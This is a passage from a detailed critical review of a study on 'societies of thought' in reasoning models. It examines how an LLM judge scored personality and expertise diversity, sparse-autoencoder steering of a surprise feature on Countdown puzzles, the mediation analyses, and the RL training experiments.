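| Critical verifier | Rechecks assumptions and looks for logical errors | Molecular formulas |
| Pragmatist/strategist | Considers the answer options and decides under uncertainty | None |

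Four of the voices work on organic chemistry and the fifth has no subject, so none of them contributes knowledge from another field. Together they resemble one chemist at different stages of a long problem, or a team of chemists who have divided up the work.

The descriptions from the reinforcement-learning experiment are similar. In a trace on the arithmetic puzzle, the judge credited one voice with expertise in "basic arithmetic and methodical problem-solving" and the other with expertise in "metacognition and logical assessment". Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. The second voice had remarked that the attempts so far had failed and that the puzzle might be impossible. Calling this expertise makes a difference in the voices' roles look like a difference in what they know.

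The judge's instructions encourage it to describe voices by the jobs they do. It has to identify a voice's cognitive function as well as its expertise, and to treat a change of job, such as moving from calculation to verification, as a possible sign of a new voice. A judge that follows these instructions will often separate voices by job and then describe the same jobs in the profiles, so the profiles will differ even if every voice has the same knowledge.

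The expertise score depends heavily on how the judge divides a trace into voices, as the sentence-rewriting task shows. In DeepSeek-V3's answer, the judge found a single voice and described it as an expert in creative writing and linguistic analysis that generates alternative phrasings, evaluates redundancy and puts together a revised sentence. In DeepSeek-R1's trace on the same task, the judge divided similar work among seven voices, including one that produced alternatives and another that checked them against the original meaning. DeepSeek-V3's trace has an expertise diversity of 0 because the judge assigned all the jobs to one voice. The difference between the traces is not due to DeepSeek-R1 drawing on more subjects.

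(This is the description that the supplement repeats, apparently by mistake, for DeepSeek-V3's chemistry answer. The personality scores in the two rows differ, which suggests that only the description is out of place. With a single voice, the trace's expertise diversity is 0 either way.)

Besides the theoretical physicist and the software engineer, Kim and colleagues' examples include two fields, finance and creative writing. They don't report how many of the descriptions name a field, a job or both. Jobs are probably common, because more than half of the problems are short puzzles, and a second academic subject seems unlikely to help with evaluating a Boolean expression or counting objects.

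E doesn't separate differences in task from differences in field. For a question about whether a drug lowers blood pressure, one trace might contain a pharmacologist who plans the answer, another who does the calculations and a third who checks them. Another trace might contain a pharmacologist, a statistician and a heart specialist. Because the descriptions differ within each trace, both traces would count as diverse and could receive the same score.

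If the first kind of trace led to better answers, it would probably be because planning and checking prevent mistakes. A single careful reasoner could do the same, and the study already counts verification separately. If the second kind did, it might be because the model used relevant knowledge from several subjects. Only this second explanation closely resembles the usual argument for mixed expertise in human groups, which is that members know different things. Even then the analogy is loose, because one set of parameters produces all the voices in a trace. A statistician's voice can't supply facts the model lacks, although writing in that voice might help the model use facts it would otherwise leave out.

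Kim and colleagues could separate the two meanings by having the judge describe each voice's field and job separately, then calculating one diversity score for fields and another for jobs. In the chemistry trace, the job score would presumably be high and the field score close to 0.

In another part of the study, Kim and colleagues classified features of a model's internal activity using a narrower definition of expertise: specialized knowledge in professional or academic fields, such as medicine, law and finance. The critical verifier's habit of rechecking earlier steps would not qualify. Greater variety among the expertise-related features is therefore weak support for the expertise scores, which depend partly on differences that the narrower definition excludes.

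## Steering an internal feature: effects on diversity and accuracy

The judge's scores describe finished text, so they can't show what helped the model reach a correct answer. To look for causes, Kim and colleagues strengthened a single feature inside a small model while it was writing. The feature responds to words like "Oh!". Strengthening it raised accuracy, made the traces more conversational, and activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. Because the same intervention produced all of these changes, the experiment can't show that the wider range caused the higher accuracy.

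### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's activity at that token is a vector, which has 4,096 numbers in the model used here. The separate numbers are hard to interpret because each contributes to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. It works in two steps:

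z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the model's vector, and the W and b terms are numbers that the autoencoder learns in training. The encoder (the top line) produces z, a list of 32,768 activations, one for each feature. The function σ sets weak activations to zero, so only a few features are active at any token. The decoder (the bottom line) multiplies the direction of each active feature by its activation and adds up the results. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while penalizing the use of many features.

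Suppose the model's vector is (3, 4) and the available features A, B and C have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the vector from A and B, with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty is lower if it uses C alone, with an activation of 5.

This training does not assign meanings to features. Researchers label them afterwards, usually by having a language model read passages in which a feature is active. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an autoencoder's features as detectors without known labels and cautions that they may not cover everything the model represents.

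Kim and colleagues worked with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Their autoencoder takes the model's activity at layer 15 as input and was trained on SlimPajama, a large general-purpose text collection. It appears to belong to a family of autoencoders that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released in February 2025 and that Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* (2025) lists. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, which announced autoencoders for the full DeepSeek-R1, reports that steering the full model took "some novel insights". Results from the small model may therefore not carry over to the model whose traces the judge scored.

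### How the study chose feature 30939

For each of the 32,768 features, Kim and colleagues collected about 50 passages in which the feature was active. A small model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, judged whether each passage came from a conversation. The share judged to be from a conversation is the feature's conversation ratio. They kept features with a ratio above 50% that also tended to be active within the first four tokens of a sentence.

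They picked feature 30939 from these candidates. Gemini-2.5-Pro had summarized it as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment", and a typical trigger is "Oh!" in a reply to someone. They chose it because research on human conversation links expressions of surprise to a change of perspective. Its conversation ratio is 65.7%, in the top 1% of all features. It is active on only 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,000.

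At a ratio of 65.7%, about a third of the sampled passages were not conversational. With only 50 passages sampled, the true share of conversational passages could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 79%, even if the judge made no mistakes. The feature is better described as detecting certain interjections that are common in conversation than as detecting conversation itself.

Kim and colleagues started their search from conversation in ordinary text, whereas Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from vocabulary that reasoning models favour. Kim and colleagues' result is more interesting because they didn't select the feature for any known connection with reasoning.

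### Steering and its effect on accuracy

Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activity as the model writes:

h′ = h + s × d

Here h is the layer-15 vector at the current token, d is the decoder's direction for feature 30939, and s is the strength. The model continues from h′ instead of h, and steering repeats this addition at every token. In the example above, steering feature C with a strength of 10 would move (3, 4) to (9, 12). A strength of −10 would move it to (−3, −4), well past the point where C is inactive. Because feature 30939 is already inactive at almost every token of ordinary text, negative steering mostly pushes the model into unusual states rather than just switching the feature off. Positive steering is also artificial, because it adds a signal at every token that normally appears only once in thousands of tokens.

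Kim and colleagues tested the model on 1,024 Countdown problems, in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They tried seven steering strengths from −15 to +15.

Without steering, the model solved 27.1% of the problems. Steering at +10 raised this to 54.8%, and steering at −10 lowered it to 23.8%. Accuracy was lower at +15 and −15. Kim and colleagues attributed this to excessive steering and left those two settings out of the later analysis.

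Gemini-2.5-flash-lite marked each answer correct if its final value matched the target. A short program could have done this exactly, and could also have checked that each answer used only the given numbers. Some marking errors are likely, but they would have to differ greatly between steered and unsteered answers to produce a 28-point gap.

Steering also changed how the model wrote. The table gives the change in the average number of instances of each behaviour per trace, compared with no steering. The figures for conversational behaviours, but not cognitive behaviours, are adjusted for trace length.

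| Behaviour | At +10 | At −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +2.20 | −0.83 |
| Shift of perspective | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 |
| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 |
| Setting subgoals | +0.62 | −0.17 |
| Working backwards | +0.81 | −0.35 |

The conflict figures fit poorly with the idea that disagreement between voices drives accuracy. Accuracy rose by 28 points at +10 and fell by only 3 at −10, but conflict fell more at −10 than it rose at +10, and shifts of perspective changed by similar amounts in both directions. Verification and question-and-answer sequences match the accuracy results better, because both rose at +10 by more than twice as much as they fell at −10.

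### Random features as a control

Adding any large vector to a model's activity might change its accuracy, so Kim and colleagues also steered features picked at random. One group contained 300 conversational features, which had above-average conversation ratios and were active near the starts of sentences. The other contained 300 non-conversational features, which had below-average ratios. The model attempted 16 random problems with each feature steered, for a total of 4,800 attempts per group. The steering strength for each feature was twice its highest activation in the sampled text.

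Accuracy was 4.17 percentage points higher with the conversational features (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). Kim and colleagues conclude that conversational dynamics, rather than arbitrary disturbance of the model, drive the improvement. The control rules out the simplest version of the disturbance explanation, since feature 30939 improved accuracy far more than a typical feature from either group.

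The comparison between the groups is less well controlled, because only the conversational features had to be active near the starts of sentences. Such a feature may affect the first word of the model's next sentence, and openings such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" can lead to a new attempt at the problem whether or not they sound like conversation. A better comparison group would have been non-conversational features that are also active near the starts of sentences.

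The 4.17-point estimate may be less certain than it looks. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis accounted for repeated use of the same problem but not for the 16 attempts that share a feature. If features vary a lot in their effects, the correct confidence interval is wider.

Feature 30939 raised accuracy by about 28 points, nearly seven times the gap between the two groups. This may be partly because "above the average" is a loose standard, so many features in the conversational group were probably only weakly conversational. Feature 30939 could also raise accuracy mainly for some reason other than its conversational character.

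### Could longer traces explain the gain?

The traces that Kim and colleagues print for one problem suggest what that something might be. The model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Unsteered, it wrote about 120 words in the style of a worked solution, used numbers it hadn't been given (2.5, 1.5 and 3), and gave a wrong answer. With steering at +10, it began "Okay, so I have this problem" and tried one combination after another. The printed trace is more than 500 words long, even with a long stretch of "extensive exploration" omitted. The model eventually found that 46 + 54 is 100 and 52 − 77 is −25, which add up to 75.

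This kind of persistence helps in Countdown because solutions are hard to find but easy to recognize. Suppose that attempts are independent, each has the same chance of success, and the model always recognizes a correct result. If that chance is 10%, three attempts would solve 27.1% of problems, which matches the unsteered score, and seven or eight would solve between 52% and 57%. Under these assumptions, making 2.5 times as many attempts would raise accuracy from 27.1% to about 55%, whatever the chance per attempt.

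This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. But it shows that trying more combinations could account for the whole gain, even if different voices contributed nothing. Steered traces also contained nearly six more verifications, which is consistent with this explanation.

Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared conversational behaviours and diversity, but they report no such adjustment for accuracy. A simple adjustment wouldn't be enough, because steering may raise accuracy by making traces longer. A more informative test would let the unsteered model keep trying until it had written as much as the steered one, and then compare their scores.

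Longer output alone does not produce correct answers, though. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) identified 25 features associated with step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-4B and suppressed them while the model worked on school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average output grew from 421 tokens to 479. To raise accuracy, the extra text in a steered trace therefore has to contain useful work, such as new combinations and checks.

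The main experiment by He and colleagues offers another explanation that doesn't involve voices. They steered a single feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only at the first step of its output. When they prompted the model for a direct answer, steering raised accuracy on the same kind of problem from 24.5% to 73.3% and average output length from 17 tokens to 83. They interpret the feature as a trigger that puts the model into a reasoning mode. When they prompted the model for step-by-step reasoning, steering raised accuracy much less, from 79.3% to 84.1%.

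Feature 30939 might act as a similar trigger. Kim and colleagues' prompt already asked the model to show its work, so He and colleagues' results suggest that steering should have had little left to trigger. But the unsteered example reads like a brief summary, while the steered one reads like the long traces of DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs this model had learned to imitate. Steering may have switched the model from one learned style to the other. Researchers could test this by starting unsteered traces with "Okay, so I have this problem". If accuracy then rose to about 55%, the feature's link to surprise and conversation would be incidental.

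### Direct and indirect effects

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain came through the four cognitive behaviours. They fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to 2,048 traces, half of them unsteered and half steered at +10. The indirect effect, through behaviours such as verification and working backwards, was 0.066 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.086), and the direct effect was 0.228 (0.183 to 0.273). The cognitive behaviours account for about 22% of the total effect by this estimate.

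The direct effect is the part of the effect that did not pass through the measured behaviours. Kim and colleagues interpret it as more effective exploration of possible solutions, which may be right, but longer traces or a change of style could produce the same estimate. If the judge's counts of the behaviours are noisy, some of the benefit of checking will also appear as a direct effect.

Kim and colleagues examined diversity of personality and expertise separately from the behaviours in this analysis, so the split between direct and indirect effects does not estimate how much diversity contributed.

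### Coverage and entropy

To measure diversity inside the model, Kim and colleagues first sorted the autoencoder's features by topic. They used short descriptions on Neuronpedia that GPT-4o-mini had written from passages that strongly activate each feature. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite scored each description from 0 to 100 for its relevance to personality and to expertise, with a threshold of 50. This gave 5,455 personality-related features (17% of the total) and 15,436 expertise-related ones (47%).

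They then calculated two measures for each trace and each class of features. Coverage is the number of different features in the class that are active at least once. Entropy shows how evenly the activity is spread among them. If p₁, p₂, ..., p_n are the features' shares of the activity, then:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ... + p_n ln p_n)

Suppose a trace activates four personality-related features, each on 3 tokens. Coverage is 4, every share is 0.25, and H is 1.39. If one feature is instead active on 9 tokens and the other three on 1 token each, coverage is still 4, but H falls to 0.84 because one feature dominates.

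The study's printed formula uses raw token counts instead of shares, so it doesn't measure evenness. In the first example it would give −13.2, and a trace twice as long with the same mix of features would give −43.0. The small positive differences that Kim and colleagues report make sense only if they converted the counts to shares, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not the calculation.

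The results for steering at +10, compared with no steering and adjusted for trace length, were as follows.

| Class of features | Features in class | Change in coverage | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality-related | 5,455 | +316 | +0.262 |
| Expertise-related | 15,436 | +391 | +0.096 |

The additional features make up about 6% of the personality-related class and 2.5% of the expertise-related class. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the rise of 0.262 for personality is equivalent to having 30% more equally active features, and the rise of 0.096 for expertise is equivalent to having 10% more. Steering therefore moderately increased the variety of personality-related features and had a smaller effect on the variety of expertise-related ones.

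These measures are calculated over a whole trace, without separating its voices. A single narrator who moves from hope to frustration could therefore activate as many personality-related features as two contrasting characters. The judge's questionnaire scores, however, measure differences between the voices in a trace. Kim and colleagues do not report testing whether different features are active in the passages that the judge assigned to different voices, which could have linked the two kinds of measure.

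The steering may also have distorted the feature measurements. Kim and colleagues added a vector at layer 15 and read the features at the same layer. If the readings included the added vector, some features may have registered as active just because their detectors respond to it, whatever the model wrote. They don't state whether they removed the vector from the readings. Running the finished traces through the model again without steering would avoid the problem.

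The study does not report coverage or entropy for the random features, so it is unknown whether the increase in variety is specific to feature 30939 or a common result of steering.

### How reliable the feature labels are

The diversity result also depends on automatic labels, some of which contradict each other in the study's tables. Kim and colleagues list the features that became more active after steering in one table for personality and one for expertise. The personality table describes feature 26139 as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement", while the expertise table describes it as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties". Feature 14476 is described as emotional themes in narratives in the first table and as quantities with their units in the second. Each feature has identical activity figures in both tables, so the conflicting labels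 describe the same measurements.

The main text cites both features as examples of personality-related activity. Since the model was solving arithmetic puzzles, the mathematical descriptions are more plausible.

Other labels don't fit the task. The personality table includes a feature for gambling and casinos. Two of the listed expertise features are labeled as alternative medical treatments and automotive engineering, yet both were fairly active even before steering. Either these labels are wrong or they describe only part of what the features respond to.

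Of the 16 expertise features in the table, 13 have descriptions about numbers or mathematics, so more variety among these could simply mean that the model tried more kinds of calculation. The personality feature with the largest increase responds to "informal expressions of confusion or frustration regarding societal issues". Countdown has nothing to do with societal issues, so the feature was probably responding to remarks such as "Hmm" or "that's not the way". If so, it has the same problem as the judge's neuroticism scores, which may also reflect expressions of doubt.

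Labels of this kind have failed stricter tests. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seem to represent reasoning because they are much more active on reasoning traces than on ordinary text. They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text without any reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

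Ma and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples for 248 of the features that had passed the word test. For each feature, it found non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. They propose that the penalty on using many features favours simple, recurring cues, such as the word "wait", over reasoning, which can take many forms.

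They tested several models, including the one that Kim and colleagues steered, but used a different autoencoder and layer. Their results do little to undermine the description of feature 30939 as a marker of surprise, because that description is already about words. They do weaken the further inference that the feature marks a change between perspectives. Researchers could determine whether the feature follows words of surprise or changes of perspective by inserting "Oh!" into a monologue and rewriting a real exchange of views without interjections.

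Ma and colleagues also steered three features in Google's Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at twice their highest observed activation. On competition mathematics, accuracy stayed the same for one feature and fell for the other two. On GPQA, accuracy fell for all three, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. Strengthening a feature associated with reasoning evidently doesn't always improve answers, so the large gain from feature 30939 needs a specific explanation. But three features in another model are too few to show how unusual that gain is.

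### A check without steering

Kim and colleagues also measured internal diversity in unsteered traces. They fed text written by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used an autoencoder to read its activity at layer 16. DeepSeek-R1's traces produced higher coverage and entropy than the other models' traces, for both personality-related and expertise-related features.

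This check avoids the artificial vector, and it processes every trace with the same model, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. It measures how another model responds to DeepSeek-R1's text, not DeepSeek-R1's own internal activity, so it is a second way of scoring the text, with feature labels in place of a questionnaire. The two methods agree, which is some evidence that the differences aren't an artifact of the judge. But frequent expressions of doubt would affect both methods, so their agreement can't show that either measures personality.

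Length is again a concern because DeepSeek-R1's traces are much longer than the others. Kim and colleagues describe an adjustment for length in the steering analysis but not in this one.

### Why the joint rise doesn't identify a cause

Steering gives good evidence that adding this vector raised accuracy, because the same model attempted the same problems with and without it. Diversity also rose, but this doesn't show that diversity caused the gain in accuracy, because verification, backtracking and every conversational behaviour rose too. Steering may have led the model to try more combinations, which made correct answers more likely and also made the language of the trace more varied.

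The existing traces could partly test whether diversity improves accuracy. If it does, then among traces steered at +10 with similar lengths and numbers of checks, those with more varied personality-related features should be correct more often. Kim and colleagues do not report this comparison. Even a positive result would only be a correlation, since harder problems might produce both more frustration and more wrong answers.

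Testing the effects of checking and diversity separately would be more convincing. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (He et al., 2026) presents a method for finding and strengthening features tied to particular reasoning strategies, such as backtracking and cross-verification. With this method, researchers could increase checking in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B without strengthening the surprise feature. If accuracy doubled while the range of personality-related features stayed the same, the gain would not require greater diversity. Researchers could also strengthen a varied set of personality-related features while holding the number of attempts constant. A rise in accuracy would then be direct evidence that diversity helps.

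## Statistical and training evidence on accuracy

Besides steering, Kim and colleagues looked for a link between conversation and accuracy by analysing the reasoning traces they had already collected and by training small models from different starting points. The training experiments are the better evidence, and they suggest that practice on written dialogues helps a small model learn an arithmetic puzzle faster. Neither approach tests whether differences between the voices matter, because the statistical analysis leaves out the diversity scores and the training experiments don't include a dialogue among identical speakers.

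### How much more conversational the traces are

The reasoning models' lead at equal length is larger for questions and answers (0.345 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.459 for QwQ-32B) than for the other three conversational behaviours.

The judge model also counted the twelve social roles in Bales's scheme, which Kim and colleagues sorted into four groups. The coefficients mean the same thing as those for conversational behaviours.

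| Group of roles | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for information, opinions or suggestions | 0.189 | 0.200 |
| Giving information, opinions or suggestions | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| Positive reactions, such as agreement | 0.278 | 0.312 |
| Negative reactions, such as tension | 0.162 | 0.450 |

The models hardly differ in giving information, because almost every trace includes some. They differ sharply in raw counts of requests for information, which average 2.67 per trace for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.01 or fewer for the instruction-tuned models.

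Kim and colleagues also measured how often asking and giving occur in the same trace, and they treat a high rate as a sign of reciprocal exchange. But if information is given in nearly every trace, nearly every trace that contains asking will contain both, so the measure adds little beyond how often asking occurs.

### Conversation on harder problems

The study measures a problem's difficulty by the judge's rating and by how many of the four instruction-tuned models answered it incorrectly. The two measures correlate moderately (Spearman's ρ = 0.53). DeepSeek-R1's conversational behaviours are more common on harder problems by either measure. The table gives averages for some of the tasks.

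| Task | Judge's rating | Models wrong, out of 4 | Questions and answers | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, main set | 5.50 | 2.30 | 6.19 | 6.01 |
| MATH, intermediate algebra | 4.80 | 2.62 | 8.12 | 4.21 |
| BigBench Hard, logical fallacies | 4.15 | 0.69 | 2.82 | 2.05 |
| BigBench Hard, ambiguous pronouns | 2.01 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 3.15 |
| BigBench Hard, Boolean expressions | 1.17 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
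| BigBench Hard, logical deduction | 1.08 | 0.43 | 2.68 | 3.12 |

The trend is loose, since logical deduction has the lowest difficulty rating of any task the study lists, yet its traces contain more conflicts than those on logical fallacies. Deduction puzzles require trying and rejecting arrangements, which the judge may count as conflict even when the puzzle is easy. Trace length probably affects the trend too, because harder problems tend to produce longer traces and Kim and colleagues describe no adjustment for length in this comparison.

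Difficulty also complicates any study of accuracy, because hard problems produce both more conversation and more wrong answers. Across problems, conversation will therefore tend to correlate with wrong answers even if it helps. A fair analysis has to compare attempts at the same problem.

### The mediation model

Kim and colleagues fitted a mediation model to estimate how much of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage comes from conversation. Like their analysis of steering, this model separates direct and indirect effects.

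Let R be 1 if a reasoning model wrote the trace and 0 if an instruction-tuned model did. Let S₁ to S₈ be the trace's counts of eight social behaviours, which are the four conversational behaviours and the four groups of roles. Let C₁ to C₄ be its counts of the four cognitive behaviours, such as verification. The equations are:

S_k = a_k R + error

C_c = d_c R + Σ_k e_ck S_k + error

correct = g R + Σ_k b_k S_k + Σ_c f_c C_c + h log(length) + error

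The term a_k is the number of extra instances of social behaviour k in a reasoning model's trace, and b_k is the change in the probability of a correct answer associated with each extra instance. For question-and-answer behaviour, a_k is 4.013 and b_k is 0.009. Their product is 0.036, so this behaviour accounts for 3.6 percentage points of accuracy in the statistical model.

The study reports the results in both the supplementary text and a table of coefficients, and the two versions disagree. The right-hand column of the table below uses the printed coefficients.

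| Route from reasoning model to accuracy | Formula | Text | From the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | g | 0.06 | 0.253 |
| Through social behaviours | Σ a_k b_k | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Through cognitive behaviours | Σ d_c f_c | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Through social, then cognitive behaviours | Σ a_k e_ck f_c | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | Sum of the four | 0.26 | About 0.33 |

(The paper's formula for the fourth route has b_k in place of a_k, but only the version above reproduces the reported 0.01.)

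The four routes in the text add up to 0.14, not 0.26. Using the direct effect from the coefficient table instead gives about 0.33, which doesn't match 0.26 either. The indirect routes are consistent between the two versions, so the problem is in the direct effect, the total or both.

The share of the accuracy advantage that passes through social behaviours depends on which total is used. These behaviours account for 0.08, which is 24% of 0.33 and fits the figure caption's "more than 20%". It is also 57% of 0.14, close to the "over 60%" in the abstract on Google's research site, so the smaller direct effect may come from another version of the analysis. In their ICML abstract, Kim and colleagues write that the social behaviours are "together accounting for the accuracy advantage", which suggests they explain all of it. But by the printed coefficients, about three quarters of the advantage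 does not pass through any measured behaviour.

Even the 24% is hard to interpret, because the statistical model adjusts for length only in its equation for accuracy. The figure therefore counts all of the reasoning models' extra questions and reactions, including those that appear only because the traces are longer. In the accuracy equation, the logarithm of length has a coefficient of −0.134. If the logarithm is natural, doubling a trace's length goes with a drop of about 9 percentage points in accuracy. Long traces probably don't cause wrong answers, since a model writes more when a problem is difficult for it, but the four routes still omit this drop while counting the extra questions and reactions that come with length.

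The comparison is also less well matched than the earlier ones. The coefficient table labels the treatment "DeepSeek-R1", but its figures match the combined averages for both reasoning models, compared with all four instruction-tuned models. Those four include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, so some of the direct effect presumably reflects model size.

### Agreement carries most of the social route

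The coefficients also show which social behaviours produce the 0.07. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Social behaviour | Extra instances per trace | Change in accuracy per instance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 4.01 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Shift of perspective | 3.27 | −0.006 | −0.020 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.76 | −0.006 | −0.017 |
| Reconciliation | 1.75 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
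| Asking | 3.28 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Giving | 46.81 | 0.000 | −0.02 to 0 |
| Positive reactions | 4.02 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Negative reactions | 9.18 | −0.001 | −0.009 |

(Giving has a range because its coefficient is slightly negative but rounds to zero, and reasoning models' traces contain many more instances of it.)

The contributions of the four conversational behaviours almost cancel out. Question-and-answer exchanges are associated with higher accuracy, while perspective shifts and conflicts are associated with lower accuracy, and all three coefficients are statistically significant. Positive reactions make up nearly all of the social route, and about nine tenths of them are agreement.

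In Kim and colleagues' own statistical model, agreement predicts correct answers and conflict predicts wrong ones. This result is awkward for a theory of productive debate, because they expected good reasoning to involve disagreement and warn that pleasant, agreeable conversation can spread errors.

The signs don't prove that conflict does harm, however. A model that is failing to solve a problem will change direction often and contradict itself, so failure may cause the conflict. Success may also cause agreement. In the steered Countdown trace that the study prints, "Yes, that's it!" comes just after the model has found the solution, and a model that never finds one has less to agree with. The same doubt about cause applies to questions and answers, the one conversational behaviour with a sizeable positive contribution.

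### Diversity is not in the model

The mediation model's twelve mediators do not include diversity of personality or expertise, although the judge had measured both in the same traces. They also omit the number of voices. None of the study's eleven supplementary tables relates diversity to accuracy, and the main text reports no regression relating the two. The statistical evidence therefore concerns how conversational a trace is and does not estimate what diversity contributes to accuracy.

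The data would allow only a limited test of whether diversity helps, because each model attempted each problem once. Comparing more and less diverse traces of the same problem would usually mean comparing different models. A better test would have one reasoning model attempt each problem perhaps twenty times, then compare correct and incorrect attempts of similar length with the same number of voices. If diversity helps, the voices in the correct attempts should be more diverse. A null result would be harder to interpret, because a model that is having trouble with a problem may produce anxious-sounding text that scores as more diverse, which could hide a benefit.

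### Rewarding only correct answers

Kim and colleagues ran the training experiments on two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow requests. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues had already trained the same two models on the same puzzle, Countdown, with a similar procedure.

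The reward for each attempt was:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

The reward combines a score for correctness and a score for layout, each either 0 or 1. A correct answer in the required layout earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in that layout earns 0.1. Training used proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far a single step can change the model. It ran for 250 steps, each with a batch of 128 problems and four attempts at each problem. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,024 other problems.

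Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% during training. Questions and answers increased first, then conflicts and shifts of perspective. Shifts peaked around step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation barely rose. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model developed conversational behaviour because it helps with reasoning.

This conclusion is hard to test with Countdown because the judge can count every failed sum as both a question with its answer and a conflict. A model that learns to try more sums before answering will therefore score as more conversational. Reconciliation stayed flat, which is consistent with this account because there is nothing to reconcile between two failed sums.

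Gandhi and colleagues observed similar learning but did not describe it in terms of voices. Their Qwen model's accuracy rose to about 60% as verification and backtracking became common, while their Llama model, which rarely did either throughout training, reached about 30%. Qwen already verified and backtracked more than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Rewards can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes, so the conversational text in Kim and colleagues' experiment probably developed from behaviors Qwen had learned in earlier training.

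Gandhi and colleagues also noticed that, late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its results and just tried one expression after another until one worked. Once the model had learned to search, it apparently no longer needed the remarks that make a trace sound like a conversation.

### The two voices at step 120

Kim and colleagues use two traces from the Qwen run to illustrate how voices emerge. At step 40, the model has to make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28. It lists ten expressions, most of which include numbers from outside the puzzle, and settles on 53 − 12 − 3, which is 38. The judge found one voice. At step 120, the model has to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. The judge found two voices, one that tries sums and another that comments on the results.

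Neither trace reaches a solution, though both puzzles have one. The first puzzle's solution is 53 + 28 + 12 − 64 = 29, and the second's is 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14.

The step-120 trace contains eight attempts, all using only addition and subtraction. Worked out correctly, they give four different values (51, 37, 163 and 31), with three attempts giving 37 and another three giving 163. These operations could not reach the target of 14, because adding and subtracting three even numbers and one odd number always gives an odd result. The first attempt already includes 66 − 56, and multiplying that difference by 3 and subtracting the product from 44 gives 14.

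A second point of view might have exposed the repeated sums, the absence of multiplication or the problem with odd and even numbers. But the commenting voice has only five short passages, none proposing a new method, and the printed trace ends without an answer.

The judge counted eight conflicts of perspectives in the trace, one for every sum. All eight were in the calculating voice's lines, and each was a mismatch between a sum and the target rather than a disagreement with the commentator.

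Kim and colleagues also interpret the word "we" as a sign that the voices recognise themselves as a group, but single authors routinely use "we" in mathematical writing. The trace uses "I" as well. One of the commentator's passages begins "I can keep trying different combinations", although the judge had assigned every attempt to the other voice. The line makes more sense if one narrator is both calculating and commenting.

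The personality scores for these traces are as follows.

| Voice | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 40, only voice | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Step 120, calculating voice | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Step 120, commenting voice | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

Besides overstating extraversion and neuroticism, the main text mixes up the two voices. In the judge's description, the methodical, calculating voice is the one that uses trial and error, and its openness score is 2. Kim and colleagues instead contrast a methodical problem-solver with a trial-and-error thinker high in openness.

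The figure caption matches the scores more closely. It correctly describes the commenting voice as more open and less conscientious than the step-40 voice, but it calls a one-point difference "substantially less conscientious" and the step-40 voice's openness score of 1.5 moderately high.

By the study's formula, the step-120 trace has a personality diversity of 0.75 for openness, 0.5 for conscientiousness, 0.25 for both extraversion and agreeableness, and 0 for neuroticism. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the large reasoning models, which stand out most in neuroticism and least in conscientiousness. One trace can't establish a trend, but the study uses this one as its example of distinct personas appearing under training, and the trace shows little diversity and no benefit from it.

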